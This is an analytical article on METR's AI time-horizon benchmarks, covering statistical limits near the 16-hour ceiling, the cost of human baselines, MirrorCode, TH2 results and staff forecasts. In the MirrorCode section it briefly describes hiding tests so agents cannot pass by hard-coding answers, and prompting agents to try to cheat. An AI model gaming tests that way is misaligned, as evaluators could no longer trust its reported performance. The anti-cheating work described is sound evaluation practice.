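The 80% time horizon still depends on the fitted slope, and Barry's corrections in the March note for METR would raise it by perhaps 20%. Giving all models the same slope might also improve the estimate. In Nguyen and Fithian's comparison, the shared slope did better on all three measures for 80% time horizons and on two of the three for 50% horizons.

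The two horizons can also rank models differently. Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% time horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% time horizon, because its curve is flatter. An 80% horizon also doesn't give a reliable estimate of the 50% horizon. METR says the two have followed very similar trends, but for individual models in the table, the 50% horizon is about 4 to 10 times as long as the 80% horizon. Multiplying the 80% figure for Mythos by ratios in that range gives estimates of its 50% horizon from 13 to 32 hours.

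The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a more basic objection before METR published the Mythos result. Greenblatt expected that as models improve, the 80% figure would depend more and more on niche tasks, which provide little evidence about automating software engineering or AI research. Once a model passes most tasks of a given length, the few it still fails determine whether it reaches 80%, and those may be unusual.

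Suppose Mythos fails a fifth of three-hour tasks, and half of those failures are on one odd kind of puzzle. A successor that could solve the puzzles but was otherwise no better would pass 90% of three-hour tasks. If its slope were still 0.8, its 80% time horizon would be about eight and a half hours instead of three, so an improvement on a tenth of the tasks would look like a large general advance. The 50% figure can also jump for such reasons, as it did when the RE-Bench problems raised the estimate for Opus 4.6, but the 80% figure depends more on the tasks that a strong model finds unusually hard.

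Greenblatt had also guessed that the best internal models were approaching an 80% time horizon of a bit under two hours. METR estimated 3.1 hours for Mythos, with an interval that includes two hours.

Even if niche tasks were not a problem, the fallback would work for only about ten months. If the 80% time horizon doubled every 129 days, it would grow from 3.1 to 16 hours in that time, and METR would then have the same shortage of longer tasks.

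As an alternative, Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each model's chance of success at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. On METR's fitted curves, Mythos passes about 76% of four-hour tasks and Opus 4.6 about 66%. These figures need no extrapolation beyond the suite, whereas a very strong model's estimated time horizon can run to hundreds of hours. But they can't exceed 100%, so the strongest models would eventually bunch near the top, as on ordinary benchmarks.

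### Demanding higher reliability

After METR published the Mythos result, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the chart. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called this a red herring. He argued that the suite runs out of long enough tasks only because METR uses an arbitrary 50% success rate, and that it has plenty of headroom at 80% and more at 95%. He added that 50% is a low bar, since unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI.

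Marcus is right that Mythos is far from perfect on METR's tasks. If its fitted curve holds at high success rates, its 95% time horizon is a little under half an hour, and many tasks in the suite are longer than that. According to the same curve, Mythos fails nearly half of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, so Marcus misdescribes the ceiling when he accepts that Mythos basically solves all of METR's tasks at the 50% level. METR could not measure its time horizon precisely because the suite had too few tasks that long or longer.

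Even when a model has room to improve, measuring the improvement also requires enough tasks. Distinguishing a 95% success rate from 90% by the two-standard-error rule takes at least 76 independent tasks of similar length, but TH1.1 has about 14 tasks per doubling of human time.

Measuring a 99% time horizon requires many more tasks. In the January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than there are in all of TH1.1. This number agrees with a standard rule of thumb. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would complete 300 independent tasks without a failure only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on that many is fair evidence that an agent's success rate is above 99%. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow collection could omit the kind that the agent would fail at in real use.

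The tasks would also have to be short, because Mythos has a 99% time horizon of between three and four minutes on its fitted curve. METR says that very short tasks are harder to design and that reliable human times for them are harder to get.

Finally, almost none of the tasks could be allowed to be broken or unfair. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and Kwa points out that METR would then estimate every model's 99% time horizon as zero. TH1.1 may already be close to this situation, since Opus 4.6 succeeded in 98% of its attempts at tasks under four minutes. Someone would have to check each failure to tell whether the model or the task caused it.

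The same difficulty affects attempts to get around METR's ceiling with other benchmarks. One LessWrong commenter converted Mythos's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified into a time horizon of 34.4 hours, about twice METR's estimate. The commenter had never published the method, because nobody knew the highest score the benchmark's tasks allow. If that maximum is about 94%, Mythos has reached it and the score sets no upper limit on its time horizon.

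### The effect on growth rates

METR needs a single number for each model to fit a trend line in the usual way, but "at least 16 hours" is only a lower bound. Malo and colleagues exclude every model with an estimated time horizon above 16 hours, a rule they attribute to METR. For models released since 2023, they get a doubling time of 129 days (interval 102 to 154). Metavert gives METR's own current figure as 129 days too (interval 104 to 158), which suggests that METR does apply the rule.

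Under this rule, whether a model stays in the fit depends on its measured time horizon, including any measurement error. A model whose true time horizon is close to 16 hours drops out if the estimate is too high and stays in if it is too low. Statisticians call this selecting on the outcome, and here it makes growth look slower than it is.

Suppose five models come out four months apart, with true time horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, so the true growth rate is one doubling every four months. METR measures the first four exactly, but its estimate for the fifth is equally likely to be 8 hours or 32. A straight line fitted by least squares to the logarithms of the estimates gives a growth rate of 0.8 doublings per four months if the fifth estimate is 8 hours, and 1.2 if it is 32.

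| Estimate for the fifth model | Keep every estimate | Leave out estimates above 16 hours | Count them as "above 16 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 hours | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **1.0** | **0.9** | **1.0** |

Keeping every estimate gives the right growth rate on average, because the high and low errors cancel out. Leaving out the high estimate removes only the error that would have raised the growth rate, so the average falls to 0.9, which corresponds to a doubling time of about four and a half months instead of four.

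The last column uses censored regression, a method for data in which some values are known only to be above a limit. Lines that predict more than 16 hours for the fifth model fit better, but the result is the same whether METR's extrapolated estimate for that model was 32 hours or 100. With a typical error of a factor of two, the best line predicts about 25 hours for that model.

In this method, "above 16 hours" describes the estimate, so the true time horizon can still be lower.

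Excluding the fifth model regardless of its estimate would also avoid the bias, because the decision would not depend on the measurement error. METR could do this by ending the fit at a release date fixed in advance. But METR then couldn't tell whether growth had changed among the newest models, which is what most people want to know.

The rule removes only one model, Mythos, from METR's TH1.1 data, and removing one model among many has little effect on the trend. The bias would grow if METR kept testing stronger models with the same suite. In the example, a sixth model with a true time horizon of 32 hours could enter the fit only if METR underestimated that horizon by at least half.

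Keeping the high estimates, such as Mythos's 17.4 hours, could exaggerate growth. In the example, errors are equally likely in both directions, but noise in the human times tends to push the strongest models' estimates up. Censored regression reduces this problem because it ignores how far an estimate is above 16 hours, but an inflated estimate could still cross that limit when the true value is below it.

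Malo and colleagues also fit a trend to 80% time horizons. As they describe the rule, a model's 50% time horizon determines whether it is included in this trend too. Mythos is therefore excluded from the 80% trend as well, even though its 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours is far below the 16-hour limit.

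## Building tasks that take people days or weeks

METR needs more tasks of 16 hours and longer before it can report precise time horizons above that length. It had already said in its progress report for December to February that measuring stronger models would mean designing longer tasks. Lee suggests tasks that take people 40, 80 and 160 hours, and expects them to keep the measure useful for at least another couple of years. If time horizons kept doubling every 129 days, as they have recently, these tasks would stop being useful sooner, because a time horizon of 17 hours would grow to 160 hours in about 14 months.

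### The price of timing people

METR's job advertisement for baseliners, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offers $100 an hour. Anyone who completes a task also gets a bonus of $50 for every hour the task takes baseliners on average, and the fastest person gets another $100 for every hour.

Suppose METR adds 30 tasks of 40 hours each, which would roughly double the number of long tasks in TH1.1, and pays three people to attempt each one. That is 30 × 40 × 3 = 3,600 hours of work, or $360,000 in basic pay. If every attempt succeeds in about 40 hours, bonuses add $10,000 per task and the total comes to $660,000. For comparison, the baselines for TH1 took 2,529 hours in total. One of the METR paper's authors said in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining.

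Many attempts would fail, though. On METR's longer tasks, often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed, and their success rate at 12 hours was only a little above 20%. This table shows what it would cost to get three successful times for each of the 30 tasks, if people who fail also work for the full 40 hours:

| Attempts that succeed | Attempts per task | Total hours | Basic pay |
|---|---|---|---|
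| All | 3 | 3,600 | $360,000 |
| Half | 6 | 7,200 | $720,000 |
| One in five | 15 | 18,000 | $1.8 million |

The last row is about nine years of full-time work, though it would be less if some people gave up early. If METR stopped at three attempts per task and half of all attempts succeeded, about four of the 30 tasks would have no completion time from a successful attempt.

### Finding people who can finish

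A 40-hour attempt takes a full working week, and a 160-hour attempt takes four weeks. Lee doubts that METR could persuade experienced programmers to take on tasks that take several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs. METR advertised part-time work and asked recruits to do at least 16 hours before the end of January, which is less than half of one 40-hour attempt.

Fewer people also have the skill to finish longer, harder tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* discusses an HCAST task its writer contributed, which no baseliner ever completed. METR estimated how long the task takes mainly from the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and it paid both of them more for a higher number. The contributor vouches for the tester's honesty but distrusts the result. In METR's data, the easy version of the task takes 18 hours and the hard version takes 10.

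In its advertisement, METR also forbids baseliners from using language models. According to *Cyborg evals*, a LessWrong post, this rule is now a problem because almost all software engineers depend on AI and would work more slowly without it than engineers did a few years ago. A task that took someone eight hours in 2024 might now take 20. METR would then record new tasks as two and a half times as long as equally hard old ones, and time horizons would seem to jump when METR added the new tasks.

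The 20 hours is an illustration, and the post does not measure how much slower engineers have become. It has better evidence that people turn down work they would have to do without AI. When METR surveyed developers for a study of how much AI speeds them up, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reader suggested hiring competitive programmers, who still practise unaided, but contest problems are very different from professional work, and it is hard to write one that takes 8 to 30 hours.

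### Work that one person can do alone

The easiest way to make a long task would be to join short ones together, but METR's definition of a task rules out work that people could do in parallel, such as a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. METR applies the same reasoning to searching for a few facts in ten million words of text, since many people could each search a part.

Ten unrelated four-hour tasks would make a poor 40-hour task for the same reason. Ten people could finish them in half a day. An agent that passes 80% of four-hour tasks would pass all ten about 11% of the time, so the result would measure its reliability on four-hour tasks, not its ability to manage a week-long project.

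Real projects of a week or more can rarely be divided this way, but they usually involve other people. In the January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa pointed out that every task in METR's suite is self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. The suite has no tasks where the agent talks with a person as it works. Kwa therefore sees no right answer to what a three-year time horizon would mean. It could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback at all.

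Lee adds that the goals of a long project can change, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is any good. A task designer can remove these complications by fixing the goal in advance and scoring the work with code. The resulting task is fair to both agents and baseliners, but it leaves out much of what makes long projects difficult.

AI companies train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, so any task METR can score automatically is also the kind of task companies can train on. Kwa concludes that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training problems, which is hard to achieve.

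### Models that improve in the meantime

Kwa says METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one to two years. With a doubling time of 129 days, time horizons grow about sevenfold in one year and fiftyfold in two. If the best model had a time horizon of 17 hours when METR began a suite, and the suite took a year to build, it would need tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, to match the best model at release.

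Kwa has said that METR's researchers spent several person-years getting the baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench, and that the set is still incomplete, so a year is not a pessimistic assumption.

In *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, two benchmark developers discuss how to work faster. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, recommends testing models on a few of the hardest planned tasks early. If models can already do them, the developers can change course before building the rest. Burnham also thinks a benchmark that models have solved by its release is still useful, because it measures what they can do.

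Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who develops MirrorCode, notes that several people can write tasks in parallel. AI also helps with the work, and he guesses, with little confidence, that it roughly doubles the speed. Both make it faster to write tasks and build the software around them, but neither reduces the time a person needs to finish a 160-hour baseline.

### Whether money would solve the problem

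In April 2026, critics on LessWrong argued that METR's shortage of long tasks was easy to fix because METR had the money and should add more. Kwa replied that he expected tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time, and also less valid, until the time horizon is no longer worth maintaining in its original form.

Each time models' time horizons double, METR needs tasks twice as long, and each person's attempt takes twice as many paid hours. For 30 tasks, pay alone would rise from $360,000 at 40 hours per task to $720,000 at 80 hours and $1.44 million at 160, even if every attempt succeeded. If horizons kept growing at their recent pace, this cost would double about every four months.

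Kwa thinks validity falls partly because most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained, so the ones METR can use become less and less typical. Kwa also thinks AI's effect on the world depends more on how much it speeds up people's work than on its time horizon. Most people might therefore learn little of what they want to know from a very precise estimate of a 200-hour time horizon.

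The HCAST contributor supports the critics on one point. Writing an approximately 20-hour task took less than 20 hours and was fairly easy. Most of the effort went into putting the task in METR's format and finding and managing the tester. The contributor believes many people would gladly write such tasks for a couple of thousand dollars each. At that price, 30 tasks would cost about $60,000, a sixth of the basic pay for timing people on them.

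The critics are probably right about the next doubling or two. Even $1.8 million is little compared with AI companies' revenue, which is the standard Burnham proposes for judging spending on benchmarks. Adamczewski expects the value of knowing what AI can do to rise along with the cost of finding out. But more money would not give METR a supply of month-long projects that one person can do alone, or many engineers willing to do them without AI.

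Lawrence Chan of METR also told the critics that long tasks are hard to make for reasons beyond their cost, and that METR was working on the problem. He cited MirrorCode as an example of work already done. Seven months later, in November, Kinniment and colleagues presented METR's second task suite.

### MirrorCode

Rein (2026) announced the benchmark for METR in *MirrorCode* on April 10. METR funded it and developed it with Epoch AI, and the full version followed in June. The two organisations avoided several of the usual obstacles by building the tasks from existing software.

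An agent has to rewrite a complete program without seeing its source code. All the programs have a command-line interface, which means that the user types a command and gets text back. The agent receives the program's documentation, some example test inputs and a working copy of the program. It can run the copy any number of times, with any input, but cannot look inside. If the documentation does not explain how the program handles an empty file, the agent can run the copy on one to find out.

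The agent has no internet access, so it cannot look up the original code or download ready-made components. It can check its program against the visible tests at any time without ending the attempt. When a run grows too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold condenses the earlier part so the agent can continue.

To score the result, Epoch AI copies the agent's program to a separate environment without the original. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, taken from its own test suite, real-world data and cases written with help from language models. The output must match the original's exactly, including error messages, and only a program that passes every test counts as a success.

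Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agent. Otherwise the agent could pass the tests by storing the right answers in a table instead of writing a working program. Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded with the current version of the scaffold.

The 25 programs in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* come from seven areas, including bioinformatics, cryptography and programming-language interpreters. Ten are in the "Small" group and 15 in the "Medium" and "Large" groups. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, gives the sizes of three. Gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees, has 16,000 lines of code. Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuring software, has 61,000. Qsv_select has 87,000 but only selects and reorders columns in a data file, so line count can be a poor guide to the work involved.

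Adamczewski chose this kind of task because its difficulty can rise almost without limit. The same procedure works for a ten-line utility and, in principle, for the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. The original program also serves as a complete specification, so nobody has to answer questions or judge the result.

### How long the programs would take people

Epoch AI did not time anyone. It believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rewrite gotree, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the hardest programs at weeks to months. In the podcast, Adamczewski called such figures guesses not based on data. For example, Adamczewski thought a converter of about 16,000 lines of code for Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, would take an experienced engineer several weeks, but called this guess "extremely speculative".

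Nobody has checked how long gotree takes a person because of the cost. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, one attempt would cost between $8,000, if it took 2 weeks, and $68,000, if it took 17.

The range may also be too narrow. It extends about a factor of three on either side of its middle, whereas 80% of METR's own estimates, which were for much shorter tasks, fell within a factor of four of the measured time. MirrorCode can show that an agent completes some very long tasks, but it cannot be used to estimate the agent's time horizon without better data on how long those tasks take people.

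### What models have rebuilt

The April report drew attention because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten gotree on its own. Models were still making progress on harder programs when they reached the limit on how much text they could process, according to the announcement reproduced in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026). Epoch AI thought Opus 4.6 could plausibly rewrite Pkl with a larger budget. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, had rewritten Pkl by the June release. It also rewrote gotree in 14 hours for $251.

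Nobody has solved gotree by MirrorCode's standard. The best versions pass 2,000 of 2,001 tests and fail on an unusual case in a command for editing dates. Epoch AI reasonably regards them as near-perfect, since a customer would hardly notice the failure.

One success at this length is not very surprising, even though METR estimates the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. The curve that METR fitted to the model falls slowly, giving it a 24% chance of success on an 80-hour task and 8% on a 680-hour one, the two ends of the range for gotree. Success on many such programs would be surprising, and MirrorCode's overall results suggest that models are much better at this kind of work than the curve implies.

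In the June results, models wrote a perfect version of 17 of the 25 programs at least once. They passed more than 99% of the tests on four others, including gotree, but not on the remaining four. They struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest score at the release, 56%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

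Some of this success may come from memorisation. The original programs are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models had rewritten several programs that showed no such signs and had failed to rewrite some that did, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI cannot rule out that it helped.

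### Chan's two reservations

Chan told the LessWrong critics that MirrorCode had turned out to be less similar to the tasks already in METR's suite, and that models seemed to have partly saturated it during its development.

The tasks are specified with unusual precision. Unlike an engineer building something new, the agent can run a finished original to find out exactly what its program should do in any situation. It can also see from the visible tests how much work remains. Adamczewski thinks this is why agents can keep working for so long.

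The work may also be easier to divide than in most long projects. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suspects that AI does well on very long software tasks mainly when they could be split among a huge team of people with little background knowledge, and expects weaker results on other long tasks. Gotree has more than 40 commands, and once someone had designed the shared parts, different people could probably write many of the commands separately. The agent does have to devise the structure of the whole program, as Epoch AI stresses, but that may be a small part of several weeks' work. If so, MirrorCode's largest tasks are shorter in METR's sense than their human times suggest.

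Adamczewski confirms the saturation. The benchmark was supposed to be very hard for AI, but models can now do many of the tasks from early in the project. Adamczewski had some help from collaborators but was the main person on the project with a lot of engineering experience. Money would have helped here, at least, since Adamczewski thinks three engineers would have made the project much faster.

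Epoch AI has since dropped the ten small programs from its public ranking. Each model now attempts the other 15 three times in each of two programming languages, with up to seven days and ten billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Each model's 90 runs cover only 15 programs, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points.

Larger programs would leave models more room to improve, but testing on them is expensive even without paying people. An attempt at one of the largest current programs took 19 days and cost $2,600, and the seven-day limit would have cut it off. Ninety runs would cost about $23,000 if each cost as much as the gotree run, and $234,000 if each cost as much as the 19-day run.

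## METR's second task suite

On November 20, 2026, METR published its first results from TH2, a suite of new, harder tasks, most of them in software. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Across TH1.1 and TH2, they find that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Six months earlier, METR had declined to give a precise figure for any time horizon above 16 hours.

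### The new tasks

METR added two kinds of task, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. One kind should take people far longer than the tasks in the original suite. The other is more open-ended and tests judgment. Its results are not checked automatically, so it does not contribute to the 27-hour figure.

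Press accounts differ on where the human times come from. Newsroom America says that people had also completed the tasks, and that difficulty was set by how long they took. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that METR acknowledges in its report that the times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Faisal is more likely to be right about the new tasks, because timing people for several days is expensive. Newsroom America's description fits most of the earlier tasks.

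TH2 therefore resembles the upper end of TH1.1, where METR estimated the human times of 26 of the 31 long tasks. Adding long tasks reduces the error from having too few of them, but it doesn't make each task's human time more accurate.

Longer tasks are also more likely to reach the limits METR sets for each run. An evaluation on TH1.1 involves about 1,000 runs. METR says this should take about a day but usually takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks and people have to review suspicious runs. As part of that review, they check that the model had a large enough token budget. A run that reaches its limit counts as a failure even if the model would have finished with a larger budget, so a tight budget shortens the measured time horizon. The effect is largest on the longest tasks, which determine the strongest models' time horizons.

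### Twenty-seven hours and the working week

Some press reports said that AI can now do a full week's work. Faisal traces the claim to The Information, which reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Twenty-seven hours is about two thirds of a 40-hour week. A model with that time horizon would still pass 42–44% of 40-hour tasks if its slope were 0.6 to 0.8 (using natural logarithms), the range of the strongest models on TH1.1. The press reports are correct if "can finish" means that a model sometimes succeeds, but they overstate the time horizon by about half if readers take it to mean that the model succeeds half the time.

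### Whether the two suites agree

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. Using TH1.1 alone, METR estimated 129 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days, which includes the new figure. Time horizons would grow sevenfold in a year with a doubling time of 129 days and tenfold with one of 110 days. The starting date matters as much as the suite does. For models released since 2024, METR (2026) had found a doubling time of 109 days on TH1 and 89 days on TH1.1, so the new figure is not evidence that progress has sped up.

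A rough way to compare the suites is to take a model's time horizon on an earlier suite and calculate how fast time horizons must have grown since its release to reach 27 hours by November 20:

| Starting model | Released | Time horizon | Doublings to 27 hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 4.8 | 4.4 months |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 3.3 | 3.6 months |
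| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.5 | 4.9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 1.2 | 8.1 months |

The figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes from TH1 and the others from TH1.1. The results for the two models from November 2025 are quite different, which is why METR fits a trend to many models instead of comparing two.

The last row is harder to explain by chance in the choice of model. If time horizons had started at Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubled every 3.6 months, they would have reached about 75 hours by late November, 2.8 times the reported maximum. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had an imprecise estimate of 17.4 hours in the spring, makes the mismatch larger.

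Part of the difference comes from the dates. The best model in METR's results was released before METR published its post, so the table somewhat overstates the doubling times. If the model came out three months before the post, the doubling time in the last row would fall to 5.6 months, still well above 3.6.

Progress may have slowed since February, but more likely the two suites give different estimates for the strongest models. Alexander Barry had already cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7.6 by correcting for noise in the human times. Starting from 7.6 hours, the implied doubling time is 5.2 months without adjusting for release dates and 3.6 months with the three-month adjustment. The new tasks may also be harder for AI than TH1.1 tasks with the same human time.

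That second difference would not have to be large. Suppose a model with a slope of 0.8 passes 60% of the ten-hour tasks in one suite and 40% in another. Its time horizon is 16.6 hours on the first suite and 6 hours on the second, which is a difference of a factor of 2.8.

When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 estimates, which allows a direct comparison of the two suites. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed major changes to their scaffolds, or had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This is a weak test for the strongest models, because their intervals are so wide that two estimates can differ by a factor of three and still be compatible.

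Nguyen and Fithian recommended in October that readers interpret time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. METR's November post has an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics. For two suites, the most useful plot would show one model's success rate against human time, with each suite in its own colour. If tasks that take humans the same time are equally hard for the model in both suites, the two sets of points should lie along one curve where the task lengths overlap.

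### What errors in the estimated times could do

If METR's estimates for the new tasks are all too high or too low by the same factor, the 27-hour figure is off by that factor too. ErnestScribbler considered an error of a factor of 2.3 either way, which would give a range from 12 to 62 hours. A larger suite would not narrow this range, because the error is the same for every task.

Random errors tended to raise the strongest models' estimated time horizons on TH1.1, but they could lower them on a suite of harder tasks.

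Let c be the typical human time of a suite's tasks, h a model's true time horizon and h′ the one METR would measure. If the true times and the errors are both normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, then

h′ = c · (h/c)^(1/ρ), where ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the spread of the tasks' true times and σ is the spread of the errors, both measured as standard deviations of natural logarithms. Since ρ is less than 1, errors push every measured time horizon away from c. Models that fail most of the suite look weaker than they are, and models that pass most of it look stronger.

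Suppose the typical task takes 20 hours and two thirds of tasks are within a factor of 4.5 of that, which makes τ 1.5. Suppose also that σ is 1.05, the value Barry found when checking METR's earlier estimates. A model with a true time horizon of 10 hours would then be measured at about 7 hours, and one with a true time horizon of 40 hours at about 56. The measured horizons would be three doublings apart instead of two, so a true doubling time of 5.4 months would appear to be 3.6 months.

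The distortion is much smaller when tasks cover a wide range of lengths. For tasks spread evenly from one second to 30 hours, roughly as in TH1.1, errors of the same size exaggerate growth by only about 10%. So a trend that includes TH1.1 is more reliable than one based on the new tasks alone, provided the two suites' human times are comparable.

### How far the ceiling has moved

If the 27-hour estimate is sound, the ceiling has risen from 16 hours to at least 27. That is three quarters of a doubling, or less than three months of progress at the new rate. The ceiling may have risen further, since the new suite has tasks much longer than the old suite's 30-hour maximum.

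How much further depends on how many tasks there are at each length, and the Fisher information formula gives a rough idea of what a suite needs. If a model has a slope of 0.8, each independent task close to its time horizon contributes information of 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16, counting one attempt per task. The standard error of the logarithm of the time horizon is 1/√(0.16n) for n such tasks, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way:

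| Upper limit ÷ lower limit | Independent tasks needed near the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 |

The formula works reasonably well for TH1.1. For Opus 4.6, which has a flatter slope of 0.6, it predicts that about 29 tasks would produce an interval as wide as METR's, and TH1.1 has 31 long tasks.

METR would need about 50 independent tasks that take people from roughly one day to a couple of weeks to make the interval around 27 hours as narrow as the one for Opus 4.5. The upper limit of the Opus 4.5 interval was about four times its lower limit.

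Even a large rise in the ceiling would not last long at the new rate. The next table takes the task lengths that Lee proposed as possible ceilings and shows how soon the best model would reach each one, starting from 27 hours:

| Ceiling | Doublings above 16 hours | Time until a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.3 | 2 months |
| 80 hours | 2.3 | 6 months |
| 160 hours | 3.3 | 9 months |

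A suite that could measure time horizons of up to 160 hours would give METR less than a year to build the next one.

### What METR's staff had expected

Late in 2025, a METR employee informally polled colleagues about what the longest time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The best published estimate at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On average, the 12 people who answered gave a 68% chance that the longest horizon would exceed 16 hours, and the 10 who answered a second question gave a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. About half of the respondents were technical researchers.

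A lognormal distribution that matches both answers has a median of about 22 hours. It puts 27 hours at roughly the 62nd percentile, so the result was slightly higher than the staff expected. The staff were right to expect much faster growth than the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, which would have given the best model a time horizon of only about ten hours by the end of 2026.

These probabilities assumed that METR would still report a measure analogous to the time horizon it used then. The respondents gave that only about a 60% chance, because METR's attempts to add long tasks might fail. Multiplying the averages gives roughly a 40% chance that METR would report a comparable time horizon above 16 hours, and a 17% chance that it would report one above 32 hours.

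TH2 probably meets the condition, because METR still defines the time horizon by human time and a 50% success rate. But TH2 has new tasks and relies more on estimated times, so the match is looser than it looks from the number. If TH2 gives lower time horizons than TH1.1 would have, the staff's forecasts were too low by more than the comparison shows.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast raises the same problem. In January 2026, before joining METR, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. In March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Measured on TH2, the best public model in November was only slightly above the original median.

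### Outside reactions

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised that models do worse on open-ended tasks and said a fuller understanding would take much more work. He praised the wider variety of tasks, which would be useful even if METR had not added longer ones.

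In a blog post published the same week, OpenAI reported that its models perform worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Faisal gives Naam's figures for tasks inside the companies, at an 80% success rate, as about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI.

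Naam compared these figures with METR time horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. For the leading model on September 1, the estimated 80% time horizon was 26.7 hours, 177 times the figure for Google.

TH2 suggests that the extrapolation was far too high. METR's longest measured time horizon in November was 27 hours at a 50% success rate. On TH1.1, the 50% time horizon of recent models was about 4 to 10 times as long as the 80% one. At those ratios, the 80% time horizon would be 2.7 to 6.8 hours, or 18 to 45 times Google's figure of nine minutes. Part of that gap may reflect a difference between models, since Google's figure may not describe the model with the longest time horizon.

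Naam also responds to the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to pass 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and with a slope of 0.8 its 80% time horizon would be almost six times shorter. Correcting for this would reduce the gap to a factor of between 3 and 8. Naam credits METR with understanding the difference between benchmarks and real work, and with trying to reduce it in the November report.

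## Measuring strong agents without timing people on long tasks

TH2 still depends on human times, and most of the times for its new tasks are estimates. In an April 2026 reply to METR's critics on LessWrong, Thomas Kwa listed ways to avoid paying people for ever longer attempts, such as having AI estimate how long a task would take or using observational data. He added that many of the new measures would not be in human hours.

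### AI estimates of human times

The cheapest substitute for timing a person on a task is to ask a language model how long the person would need. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tries this on WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. In one task, the data are a thousand sets of 512 points, and in each set some points trace a shape and the rest are noise. The model being tested has to write a program that learns to tell five shapes apart and runs in under two minutes.

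WeirdML's creator could not afford to time people, so four language models estimated how long the median AI researcher would take without AI help. Each model was given the task, a description of the researcher's working conditions and examples of code that had earned various scores. It then gave separate estimates for reaching scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%. The 17 tasks therefore produced 85 combinations of task and score. Some of these have estimates of weeks or months, so this suite has no shortage of long tasks.

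Fitting a success curve like METR's then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 37.7 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 21.6 to 62.4 hours. The upper limit is about three times the lower one, compared with about twelve times for METR's estimate. But the WeirdML interval comes from resampling the 17 tasks and leaves out any error shared by the four models' time estimates.

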